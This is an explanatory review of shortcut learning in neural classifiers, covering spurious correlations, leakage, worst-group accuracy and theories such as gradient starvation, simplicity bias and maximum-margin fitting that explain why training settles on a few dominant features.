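# Shortcut learning in neural classifiers: how a few strong features come to dominate decisions, and the effect on false positives and generalisation

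## What is a shortcut, and when is relying on a strong feature a fault?

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs such as photographs, messages or medical records into classes. Training adjusts its many numerical weights until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Shortcut learning happens when the trained classifier relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data, and in test data of the same kind, but not under the conditions where people intend to use the classifier. The feature may be a single word, the background of a photograph or a hospital's mark on an X-ray. Because the usual tests contain the same feature, the classifier can score almost perfectly on them. Researchers often call such features "spurious", and use "shortcut learning", "spurious correlation" and "Clever Hans behaviour" for largely the same phenomenon.

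Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated the problem with a toy example. They drew 4,000 images, each with one white shape on a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels, half of them stars and half moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left quarter of the canvas, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. A network of three fully connected layers reached 100% accuracy on these images. When the researchers tested it on 2,000 images with the shapes placed at random over the whole canvas, accuracy fell to 51.0%, close to chance, because the network had learned where stars and moons appear but nothing usable about their shapes.

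They also trained a convolutional network, which cannot use position because it applies the same small filters everywhere in an image. It scored 100% on both sets. This does not show that the network used shape, because the test changed only position. The moons were also smaller than the stars, so counting white pixels would have separated them too.

### Where overfitting ends and shortcuts begin

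Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules, meaning fixed ways of assigning a label to an input, into four nested sets. The first set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "call it a star if any pixel is white", which fails because both shapes contain white pixels. The second contains the rules that label the training images correctly. Some of these overfit, meaning they depend on accidents of the training examples and fail on fresh examples from the same source. A lookup table of the 4,000 images would be the extreme case. The third set contains the rules that also label those fresh examples correctly. For stars and moons, it includes at least three rules, based on shape, number of white pixels, and position. The fourth contains the intended solution, here shape, which still works when position or size changes.

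| Decision rule | Training images | New images from the same source | Images with position randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails |
| Lookup table of training images (overfitting) | works | fails | fails |
| Position of the object (shortcut) | works | works | fails |
| Shape of the object (intended) | works | works | works |

An ordinary test set therefore distinguishes overfitting from shortcut learning, because it exposes only overfitting. Developers usually shuffle their labelled data, train on one part and test on the rest. This makes the test data in-distribution, meaning that they come from the same source as the training data, so a shortcut feature still predicts the label in them. To expose a shortcut, a tester needs out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from the training data.

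Psychologists encountered the same problem with Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic before German audiences in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. It answered 89% of questions correctly when it could see the questioner and 6% when it could not.

The people who set the star-and-moon task chose shape as the right answer and position as the wrong one; nothing in the training images settles that choice. They must also decide which changes in the data count as "out of distribution", as Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. No correlation survives every conceivable change, so requiring a classifier to generalise to everything would make all correlations spurious. For example, a correlation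 that holds in photographs from another city may fail in photographs from another continent.

### Counting errors, and finding where they fall

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which mistakes a classifier makes. Most two-class classifiers output a score, flag the input as positive if the score reaches a threshold, and let it pass otherwise. Suppose a filter for abusive messages checks 1,000 messages, of which 100 are abusive, and flags 120. A confusion matrix sorts the results into four cells.

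| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| Harmless | 30 false positives | 870 true negatives |

Accuracy is 96%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter flags, 30 out of 900, or 3.3%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are abusive, 90 out of 120, or 75%. Recall is the share of abusive messages that the filter flags, 90 out of 100, or 90%. If the operator raises the threshold, the filter flags fewer messages, so recall and the false positive rate both fall or stay level. Precision usually rises, but it may not if the highest-scoring messages are harmless ones that happen to contain a shortcut feature.

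Those messages are an example of a minority group. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, define groups by combining the label *y* with a spurious attribute *a*, each either 1 or −1. The attribute agrees with the label (*a* = *y*) in the two majority groups and disagrees (*a* = −*y*) in the two minority groups. In Waterbirds, one of their datasets, the task is to classify pictures as "waterbird" or "landbird". The background usually matches the bird, so a waterbird in front of land belongs to a minority group. Sagawa and colleagues report the highest error rate of any group, and worst-group accuracy is one minus that rate.

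Average accuracy can be far higher than worst-group accuracy. In the standard simulation, 90% of the training examples belong to the majority groups. A rule based only on the attribute would score 90% on this data but get every minority example wrong.

Text datasets have minority groups too. In FEVER, a dataset of factual claims with evidence for or against them, negation words tend to accompany refuted claims. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) gives the counterexample "Luis Fonsi does not go by his given name on stage", which the evidence supports. A classifier that treats "not" as a sign of refutation will get this claim wrong.

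Papers use the term "minority group" in different ways. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed defining it as a group with far fewer examples than the average group. For shortcuts, disagreement between the feature and the label matters more than the group's size. Where abuse is rare, for example, abusive messages that contain a telltale word may form a small group, but the word indicates the correct label in all of them. The minority group is usually also the worst group, but the two can differ. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) notes that the data determine the minority group, whereas the worst group depends on the method being tested.

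### Legitimate features, shortcuts and leakage

A single feature can largely determine a classifier's output without anything being wrong. Relying on it is a fault if the feature will not be available when the classifier makes a decision, or if its link to the label will not hold under the conditions of use.

Some dominant features pass both. An old problem in language processing is deciding whether a prepositional phrase belongs to the verb or to the noun before it. In "we ate spaghetti with forks" the phrase goes with "ate", and in "we ate spaghetti with meatballs" it goes with "spaghetti". Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, looked for suspicious regularities in such data and found that the verb "have" followed by "of" almost determines the answer. They do not count the pair as an artefact, because English does not attach "of" to "have" outside archaic or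 idiosyncratic phrases. A classifier that uses only those two words to decide "have a cup of tea" has therefore learned a fact about English.

A director's name in a film review passes the first check and fails the second. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses the example "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", which remains positive if another director's name replaces Spielberg's. If names still predict sentiment in the training data, the cause may be the way the reviews were collected, for instance through a search engine that returns favourable reviews of famous films. A classifier that relies on the name is using a shortcut feature and will fail on a different collection of reviews.

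Leakage fails the first check. It occurs when the input contains information about the label that will not be available when the classifier has to decide. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained three standard models, none of them a neural network, to predict which patients would die in hospital. The only inputs were the diagnosis codes of the same admission, which hospitals finalise after discharge. On held-out patients, the area under the ROC curve (the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died receives a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor) was between 0.971 and 0.976. Among the strongest predictors were the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. The link between brain death and dying is not accidental and will not weaken at another hospital, but the prediction is still useless because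 nobody has the final codes while the patient is in hospital. Of 92 published models that predicted an outcome of the same admission from the same family of databases, 37 used such codes.

*Label leakage unmasked* describes another form of leakage, in which autism screening models take as inputs the same questionnaire answers that a scoring rule uses to compute the label, so the models reconstruct the rule. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, distinguish eight types of leakage. When they re-examined research on predicting civil wars, every paper that reported an advantage for complex models over logistic regression failed to reproduce because of leakage.

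Leakage and shortcut learning can overlap. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries none. Leakage can satisfy this definition, because a diagnosis code that does not exist yet also carries no information. The two are still worth distinguishing because they need different checks. A timeline of when each input became available would expose the mortality model's fault, but testing the model at a second hospital would not if that hospital also finalised its codes after discharge.

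### What makes a feature spurious?

Both checks depend on knowing what the task is, because a feature that is relevant to one task can be spurious for another. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) starts from a set of features relevant to the task and calls every other correlation with the label spurious. If the task were to classify the birds in Waterbirds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's markings would be spurious. The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water, from those that come from sampling, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures. In either case, a correlation can be spurious however strong it is, even if it is perfect in the data.

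Researchers have not agreed on what makes relying on a strong feature a fault. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and recorded each paper's reasons for objecting to them, allowing more than one per paper. The most common reason was failure to generalise (44%), followed by irrelevance to the task (36%), social or ethical harm (28%) and unlikeness to human reasoning (18%). Only 12 papers (4%) used the statistician's criterion that the relation is not causal. In May 2026, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reported that the field still lacked a unified formal definition.

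The sharpest disagreement is about single words. Gardner and colleagues hold that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature gives any information about the label. With two classes, this means *p*(*y* | *xᵢ*) = 0.5 for every word *xᵢ*. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews, which is correlated with praise. A competent reader knows that the word can also be negated or sarcastic, and would not judge a review by it alone. On this view, the correlation reflects how people happen to write reviews, and a test of understanding has to exclude it.

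They also show why collected data will not meet the standard. Suppose someone gathers examples from a perfectly balanced source but discards a share *r* of the negative examples that contain "amazing". All the positive examples with the word remain, but only a share 1 − *r* of the negative ones do. The positive share among examples with the word is then 1 / (2 − *r*), which is 0.5 when *r* is zero and about 0.67 when *r* is one half. Collecting more data in the same way does not change that share and only makes the bias easier to detect. At a cut-off of two standard errors, a word that occurs 100 times must reach a positive share of 60% to be distinguishable from chance, while one that occurs 10,000 times needs only 51%.

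Gardner and colleagues ran a stricter version of this test on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Very many words failed, including everyday ones such as "for" and "there". The imbalance also appeared in a trained model. They gave ALBERT, a small language model, single words on their own, and compared the 50 words most strongly tied to each label with the 50 least tied to it. The model gave the label a probability 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the strongly tied words, depending on the label. Single-word inputs are unnatural, as they acknowledge, so the figures may not apply to whole sentences.

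Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that this criterion merges two different properties. A word is informative if knowing it changes the odds of the label. The label is invariant to a word if replacing the word leaves the true label unchanged. Eisenstein separated the two with a toy grammar for restaurant reviews, in which each sentence has a dish, a linking verb and an adjective. Praise for pizza and criticism of sushi each occur with probability (1 + α)/4, and the opposite pairings each occur with probability (1 − α)/4. A pizza review is then positive with probability (1 + α)/2, or 90% when α is 0.8, so "pizza" is highly informative. Yet changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" does not make the review negative. The label is invariant to the dish, and the correlation between them would not hold for a reviewer with other tastes.

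Negation gives the reverse case. In the toy grammar, a positive review can read "was delicious" or "wasn't disappointing", and a negative one "was disappointing" or "wasn't delicious". If all these forms are equally common, neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the sentiment by itself, even though changing either one reverses it. Real text almost never has this balance. Even in the toy grammar, three separate quantities must take exact values for every word to be uninformative, and a larger grammar has more such conditions. Eisenstein concludes that a useful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the task.

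The two positions differ on when a classifier may rely on a single word. By Gardner and colleagues' standard, a review classifier that relies on "amazing" has not shown that it understands language, however accurate it is. They concede that the word is useful if the goal is only to sort reviews correctly. By Eisenstein's standard, relying on "amazing" is reasonable as long as the classifier also handles the negation and context that can reverse its meaning, but relying on "pizza" is a fault even if it predicts the label equally well.

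For a classifier in practical use, Eisenstein's standard is the better guide, because almost any useful word would fail the statistical test. The test is still useful for screening, since it needs only word counts and produces a list of candidates that someone who knows the task can check, removing the legitimate words. However, it will miss shortcuts made of several words. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a four-line training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the set passes the test. But a classifier can memorise the word pairs, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

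Joshi and colleagues draw a finer distinction for words such as "not", using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature in an example changes the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label produces the label in question. A director's name scores low on both, so a classifier should ignore it. "Not" is often necessary but seldom sufficient, so a classifier should rely on it, but relying on it alone is a fault.

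This affects how to test for the fault. A classifier has a problem if deleting the director's name changes its prediction, but it may be working as it should if deleting "not" does. The informative test for "not" keeps the word in place and varies the rest of the sentence, but then the result also depends on what the tester puts there. Joshi and colleagues encountered this problem with word overlap, another feature that models tend to treat as a sign that one sentence follows from another. They gave RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, pairs that share most of their words although the second sentence does not follow from the first. It labelled 93.6% of such pairs correctly when they came from the same dataset as its training examples, but 56.2% when they came from HANS, a purpose-built test set whose pairs also depend on grammatical constructions rare in the training data.

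## Why does training settle on a few features when others would also work?

Gradient descent trains a classifier by computing how the loss, a measure of error on the training examples, would change with each weight, then moving every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. Two-class classifiers commonly use the logistic loss, also known as cross-entropy. With labels of +1 and −1, an example's margin *m* is the classifier's score multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the classifier is right and grows as the classifier becomes more confident in the correct label. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the size of its slope, 1/(1 + eᵐ), determines how strongly the example affects the next weight update.

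An example at margin −4, which the classifier gets badly wrong, has a pull of 0.982. At margin 0 the pull is 0.5, and at margin 4 it is 0.018, about 28 times smaller than at margin 0. So once a single feature gives an example a margin of 4, that example contributes very little to learning a second feature, even if the second feature would classify it equally well.

Suppose a core feature agrees with the label in all 100 training examples, and a shortcut feature agrees with it in 95. The other five examples are the minority group. If the classifier has so far used only the shortcut, the majority examples have a margin of *m* and the minority examples have a margin of −*m*. At *m* = 4, the majority examples pull towards a stronger shortcut with a total strength of 1.7, while the minority examples pull towards a weaker one with 4.9. The shortcut's influence therefore settles lower, at *m* =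 log(95/5), or about 2.9, where the two pulls are equal at 4.75. Both groups still pull towards the core feature, but their combined pull is 9.5, compared with 50 at the start of training.

Without the five exceptions, *m* would keep growing and the pull towards the core feature would fall towards zero. The outcome of training therefore depends on how many minority examples there are, and on whether the network learns to classify them correctly using the core feature or in some other way.

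### How a shortcut gets ahead

At the start of training every margin is close to 0, so every example exerts a pull of 0.5. In the same 100 examples, the net pull is 50 towards the core feature and 45 towards the shortcut, because the five exceptions cancel five of the others. If the two features were equally strong inputs, the weight on the core feature would grow faster from the start.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, show that training favours the shortcut over the core feature when βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c, where α is the share of majority examples and βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature. The shortcut must be more than about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature if α is 95%, and more than five times as strong if α is 60%. They don't strictly define "strength", but it is close to availability,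 which is how easily a network can extract and use a feature.

Their proof applies to early training in a simplified network. It uses the neural tangent kernel, which approximates the output of a very wide network as a linear function of its weights. Under this approximation, the features are fixed at the start, and training only changes how much each one contributes to the output. Fazla and Hashemi observed the same order of events in a real network, ResNet-50. They trained it on Waterbirds and recorded its output for landbirds on land, using the whole picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The output for the background alone levelled off much sooner than the output for the bird alone.

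Learning a shortcut feature first does harm mainly if the network doesn't go on to learn the core feature equally well. Several theories try to explain why it may not.

### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation". It considers a class in which every example contains one feature and only some examples contain another. Neither feature occurs outside the class, so either one is enough to identify it. Training stops once the network reaches a required confidence on every example of the class.

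They proved that when an example contains only the rarer feature, the network's confidence, expressed in log-odds, is at most the required confidence multiplied by the feature's frequency. If the required confidence is 99.99%, or 9.2 in log-odds, and the rarer feature occurs in 10% of the examples, the limit is 0.92, or 72% confidence. The limit is 99% if the feature occurs in half of the examples, and 52%, barely better than guessing, if it occurs in 1%. The proof relies on strong assumptions, such as that each neuron responds to only one of the two classes from the beginning.

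In an accompanying experiment, they brightened every dog and darkened every cat in a set of photographs, then trained a standard deep network on the altered pictures. It classified 100% of the altered test pictures correctly but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones. The network could also have used whiskers, ears and outlines, which were still visible in the training pictures. The experiment shows that brightness decided the output, but not whether the network had learned nothing about the animals' shapes or had learned something too weak to affect the output.

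Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned the idea into a formal definition. They begin with a matrix that has one row per training example and one column per network weight. Each entry is the amount by which the output for that example would change if that weight changed slightly at the start of training. They multiply each row by the example's label and then apply singular value decomposition, a standard method that breaks a matrix into independent directions and ranks them by size. This gives them three quantities:

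- A feature is one of these directions in the space of network weights.
- Its strength *s* is the size (the singular value) that belongs to the direction.
- The network's response *z* to the feature is the sum of the margins of all examples, each multiplied by the amount of the feature in that example.

Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to feature 2, even though feature 2 itself has not changed. The formal condition is dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0, where z₂ is the network's response to feature 2 at the end of training.

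Pezeshki and colleagues prove this inequality in their Theorem 2 for a two-class task, using the neural tangent kernel approximation and cross-entropy loss with a small penalty on large weights. The task has two features, one stronger than the other, and each example consists almost entirely of one feature with a small amount of the other mixed in. Without this mixing, a large margin on one feature's examples would not reduce learning of the other feature. The theorem establishes the direction of the effect but not its size, so the network may still learn a starved feature fairly well. The researchers expect serious damage where the features differ greatly in strength.

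An experiment with two classes of points in a plane illustrates how training can settle on one feature and ignore another. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow gap between the classes, so a straight line could separate them. The network then used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, three common forms of regularisation, another optimiser and another architecture did not restore the curved boundary.

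Starvation can also reduce overfitting when new data contain the same dominant feature as the training data, because a network that ignores weaker features also ignores many patterns that appear in the training set only by chance. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that this partly explains why very large networks generalise well.

The harm arises when the dominant feature is missing or misleading in new data. In their example, a red arrow marks the best move in every position in a chess book. A network trained on the book can learn chess or learn to follow the arrows, and either gives zero loss. They consider learning the arrows harmless in itself, but once the arrows give the right answer, almost no training signal remains for learning chess, even though the book contains all the information needed. As a remedy, they propose penalising large outputs.

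Their Colored MNIST experiment is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks. The network has to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, and each digit is red or green. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier based on shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 80% of one part of the training data and 90% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. A standard network reached 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test data. Colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so any method that minimises training error would rely heavily on it, with or without starvation.

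Their test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, avoids this objection because the label is the hair colour visible in the picture. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training data. A standard network classified 94.6% of the test pictures correctly, but only 40.4% in the group where it did worst.

### Simplicity bias

Another explanation is that training favours simple features over complex ones, whatever their frequency. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. If all positive examples lie on one side of a point and all negative ones on the other, one piece is enough. If positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four.

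To find out which features a trained network used, researchers shuffled the values of selected features among the test examples, so that those values no longer matched the labels. In one experiment, the data contained one simple feature and 249 complex ones, and each feature alone predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling all 249 complex features left the network's performance unchanged, whereas shuffling the simple one reduced it to chance. In related tests, shuffling the complex features did not change the network's confidence either.

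They obtained the same result with images. Each picture in their MNIST-CIFAR dataset joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always appears with a car, and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. Lack of capacity does not explain this, since one of the four, GoogLeNet, classified the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy.

The bias persisted even when the simple feature was the worse predictor. Shah and colleagues combined a simple feature that could predict 95% of the labels with several complex ones that could predict all of them. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. Networks trained without that feature scored 100%. The networks trained with it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training data, which is more than the simple feature alone allows. They must have fitted most of the training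 examples it could not predict in some way that did not carry over to new data.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. The proof uses data with one feature that separates the classes with a single straight boundary, another along which the classes form three bands, and many coordinates of pure noise. After a few updates, the weights on the simple feature are larger than those on the banded one by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of input coordinates. The weights on the banded feature hardly change from their random starting values.

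These results date from 2020 and rest on artificial data, partly because nobody had a general definition of a "feature" in natural data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, defined the term rigorously and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) later examined more natural images, in which texture determines the class. The networks learned from a few low-frequency components (broad changes of light and dark), although the many components that carry fine detail predicted the label better.

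Other recent work suggests that the strength of the bias depends on the training method and the amount of data. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a random batch of examples. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared it with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns different features at a more even pace. The test used images of digits with an added misleading pixel, whose brightness varied. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better, because the digit was the dominant feature and SGD concentrated on it. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better, because the dominant feature was now a shortcut and concentrating on it was harmful.

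*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as describing the training labels as briefly as possible. The description consists of a rule and corrections for the labels that the rule does not predict. A complex rule takes longer to state but may need fewer corrections. If it takes 1,000 extra bits to state and saves a tenth of a bit per example, it shortens the total description only when there are more than 10,000 examples. The theory therefore predicts that networks will move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grows. Marty and colleagues found that networks followed this sequence on a partly synthetic benchmark.

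### When the core feature predicts the label perfectly

In many tasks the core feature settles the label completely, as hair colour does in CelebA. A classifier could then reach zero loss with the core feature alone, and minority examples would keep pulling towards it. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, asked why networks still rely on the shortcut. They argue that simplicity bias describes only the early part of training and leaves open why the network does not learn the better feature later. To remove any difference in simplicity, they built a dataset in which a linear classifier can read off both features directly. They generate each example as follows:

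- The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
- The shortcut *z* equals *y* with probability ρ, and −*y* otherwise.
- The noise δ consists of *d* − 2 independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution.
- The input is the list [*Bz*, *y*, δ], where *B* is a number greater than 1.

The second entry of the input is the label itself, so this core feature predicts the label perfectly. The factor *B* makes the shortcut more available by enlarging it. Puli and colleagues set *d* to 300 and *B* to 10, and trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with ρ = 0.9. They tested it on data with ρ = 0.1, where the shortcut usually pointed to the wrong label.

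The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the training data but less than 40% on the test data, where it did no better than chance even after 50,000 passes through the training set. The final training loss was around one billionth, so the algorithm had not got stuck at a poor solution. On new examples, accuracy was about 90% where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% where it did not. The classifier had used the shortcut to fit the majority of the training examples and the noise to fit the rest, which the researchers call the leftover group.

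Their explanation starts from a known property of the logistic loss. When a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly, many different sets of weights will do so. Gradient descent tends towards the maximum-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among all classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 on it, which makes the sum of squared weights 1. The shortcut's entries have size 10, so a weight of 0.1 is enough, and this adds only 0.01 to the sum. However, the shortcut gives the leftover examples a margin of −1, so the noise has to add 2 to each of their margins. The classifier can do this by adding a small multiple of each leftover example's own noise to the weights. This raises that example's margin in proportion to *d*, but changes any other example's margin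 only in proportion to the square root of *d*, because the contributions largely cancel.

With *k* leftover examples, the correction adds about 4*k*/*d* to the squared weight norm, ignoring smaller terms. For 20 leftover examples and 8,000 noise values, that is 0.01. The squared norm is then about 0.02 for the shortcut and the memorised noise together, compared with 1 for the core feature alone.

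Theorem 1 assumes that the training set is large enough, that the leftover group is less than a tenth of it, that there are enough noise values for each leftover example, and that *B* is large enough. Under these conditions, with a probability that approaches 1 as the training set grows, the shortcut contributes more to the maximum-margin classifier's output than the core feature does. Accuracy on new leftover examples is then at most 50%. Allowing the classifier to combine features does not change this result, because the theorem compares the shortcut solution with every classifier that gives the core feature more influence, including those that also use the shortcut and the noise.

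The run with 300 inputs is a borderline case for these conditions because about a tenth of its examples were leftovers. It illustrates the argument, but the theorem does not guarantee its result.

This kind of fitting does not require overparameterisation, meaning more weights than training examples, although researchers often blame it on that. The classifier here had 300 weights for 1,000 examples, and a corollary of the theorem confirms the point. Penalising large weights, the standard treatment for overfitting, helped only slightly. In a run with 800 inputs, the best penalty setting raised test accuracy to about 50%. Heavier penalties gave worse results because the shortcut is the feature that needs the least weight.

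Puli and colleagues also trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 200 units on similar data, and its test accuracy stayed below 40% after 40,000 passes. For deeper networks, their evidence is indirect. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of a standard network varied by more than 20 percentage points with the learning rate and the penalty on weights. In the best run, the loss was similar in the majority and leftover groups, which suggests that the settings had kept the margins from becoming unequal. The loss functions they propose also encourage equal margins.

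The theorem on gradient starvation does not apply to this dataset. Its assumptions imply that the dot product of any two training examples is near zero, but here two examples with the same label and the same shortcut value have a dot product of about 101, plus or minus a contribution from the noise. The two theories therefore explain reliance on the shortcut in different ways. In gradient starvation, examples that the shortcut already classifies correctly stop contributing to learning the core feature. In the maximum-margin argument, even the examples that the shortcut misclassifies need not lead the classifier to use the core feature, because it can fit them using noise with smaller weights.

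### A theorem for a harder core feature

Noise can play this role because the algorithm sees the same training examples repeatedly. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a network that receives fresh examples at every step and so has nothing to memorise. It also replaces the linear classifier with a two-layer network of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise.

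Each input is a list of *d* values, all of them +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither of these values is informative about the label on its own, just as no single word is in Schwartz and Stanovsky's four-line training set. The third value is the shortcut, and it agrees with the label except in a share λ of the examples, which form the minority group. All other values are random.

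Each neuron has an incoming weight on the shortcut and an outgoing weight that carries its output into the classifier's score. Both weights start at random, so their signs often differ. The first of training's three phases is very short and makes the signs match. Every neuron then moves the score in the direction the shortcut indicates.

In the next phase, the weights on the shortcut grow exponentially. The weights on the XOR combination can grow at a similar rate, but they start far behind because their initial boost is smaller by a factor of about the square root of *d*. By the end of this phase, the network's decision matches the shortcut on almost every input.

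The last phase takes up most of training. The majority examples now have large margins, so they contribute less to the gradient. This slows the growth of the shortcut, but it also suppresses the growth of the weights on XOR, and the suppression becomes exponentially stronger as the margins increase. The signal weakens in the same way as in gradient starvation, but here the network can form new features during training.

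By the theorem, as *d* grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority group. By that point the network has seen roughly as many examples as a network of the same kind needs to learn XOR when there is no shortcut. The core feature is therefore learnable, but the shortcut prevents the network from learning it in that time.

The result holds only for very strong correlations, because the minority share λ has to be much smaller than 1/log *d*, which approaches zero as *d* grows. When a classifier uses only the shortcut, its margin stops growing at log((1 − λ)/λ), where the majority and minority examples balance. This is the same formula that gave 2.9 for five exceptions in 100. The proof needs the margin to reach about log log *d*, which it can do only if λ is small enough. The first two phases do not depend on this condition, so the shortcut takes an early lead even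 when the correlation is weaker.

LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR when the correlation is weaker. They simulated networks with 100 inputs. In the run they describe at λ = 0.1, the XOR feature remained suppressed. At larger values, the weights on the shortcut grew past the balance point and then shrank, and several neurons learned XOR after about 500 steps. The neurons divided into those that responded to XOR and those that responded to the shortcut. With a large enough minority share, the network eventually classified both groups correctly, although the shortcut neurons remained.

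They also derived a formula, for a single idealised neuron, for the time at which XOR overtakes the shortcut. Under this formula, if the weight on XOR starts at 0.01, XOR takes nearly five times as long to overtake the shortcut when the minority share is 1% as when it is 10%, and about 32 times as long when the share is 0.1%. If the minority group is small, any practical training run may therefore end before the network learns the core feature, even if the network would learn it eventually.

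This seems to conflict with the linear classifier of Puli and colleagues, which had 10% leftover examples and still relied on the shortcut after 50,000 passes. The most likely explanation is that it saw the same 1,000 examples on every pass. Once it had used noise to fit the leftover examples, they no longer moved it toward the core feature. With fresh examples, noise has no lasting connection to the label, so the leftover examples continue to affect training until the network learns the core feature.

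Batch size may also affect which features training settles on. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* models each training example as a player in a game. The example's strategy is the feature through which it influences the network, and its payoff depends on how well that influence matches the average update. In this model, gradient descent on the whole training set ends up favouring the shortcut, whereas SGD with small batches leads to the core feature. In experiments on a version of Colored MNIST, networks learned colour first and the digit later. Smaller batches reduced the bias towards colour, and adding random noise to the images increased that bias.

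LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that SGD favours the shortcut, but the two results are compatible. Their theorem requires very large batches, and their simulations used 5,000 examples per batch, so each update was close to one computed from all possible data.

### What the proofs assume

The accounts differ in the networks and data to which their proofs apply.

| Account | Network and loss | Data |
|---|---|---|
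| Tachet des Combes and colleagues | One hidden layer, each neuron active for only one class; logistic loss | Two conclusive features, one rarer than the other |
| Pezeshki and colleagues | Very wide network treated as linear in its weights; logistic loss with a small penalty on weights | Two features of unequal strength, slightly mixed |
| Fazla and Hashemi | The same linear approximation, early training only | A core feature and a stronger shortcut |
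| Shah and colleagues | One hidden layer, with the outgoing weights fixed; hinge loss, which ignores an example once its margin reaches 1 | A simple and a banded feature, both perfect, plus noise |
| Puli and colleagues | Linear classifier; logistic loss | A perfect core feature, an enlarged shortcut and noise; fixed training set |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar | Two-layer ReLU network, both layers trained; logistic loss | XOR and a linear shortcut; fresh examples, vanishing minority group |
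| *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* | ReLU network assumed to contain separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut; squared loss | One core feature and one shortcut |

All of these results are proved only for simplified networks. The XOR theorem comes closest to ordinary practice because it covers both layers of a nonlinear network without a linear approximation, but it applies only to two-layer networks and one artificial task. The approximation used by Pezeshki and colleagues and by Fazla and Hashemi fixes the features in advance, so it cannot describe a network that develops a core feature late in training. The game-theoretic account assumes that a core feature already has its own part of the network, so it does not explain how that part forms.

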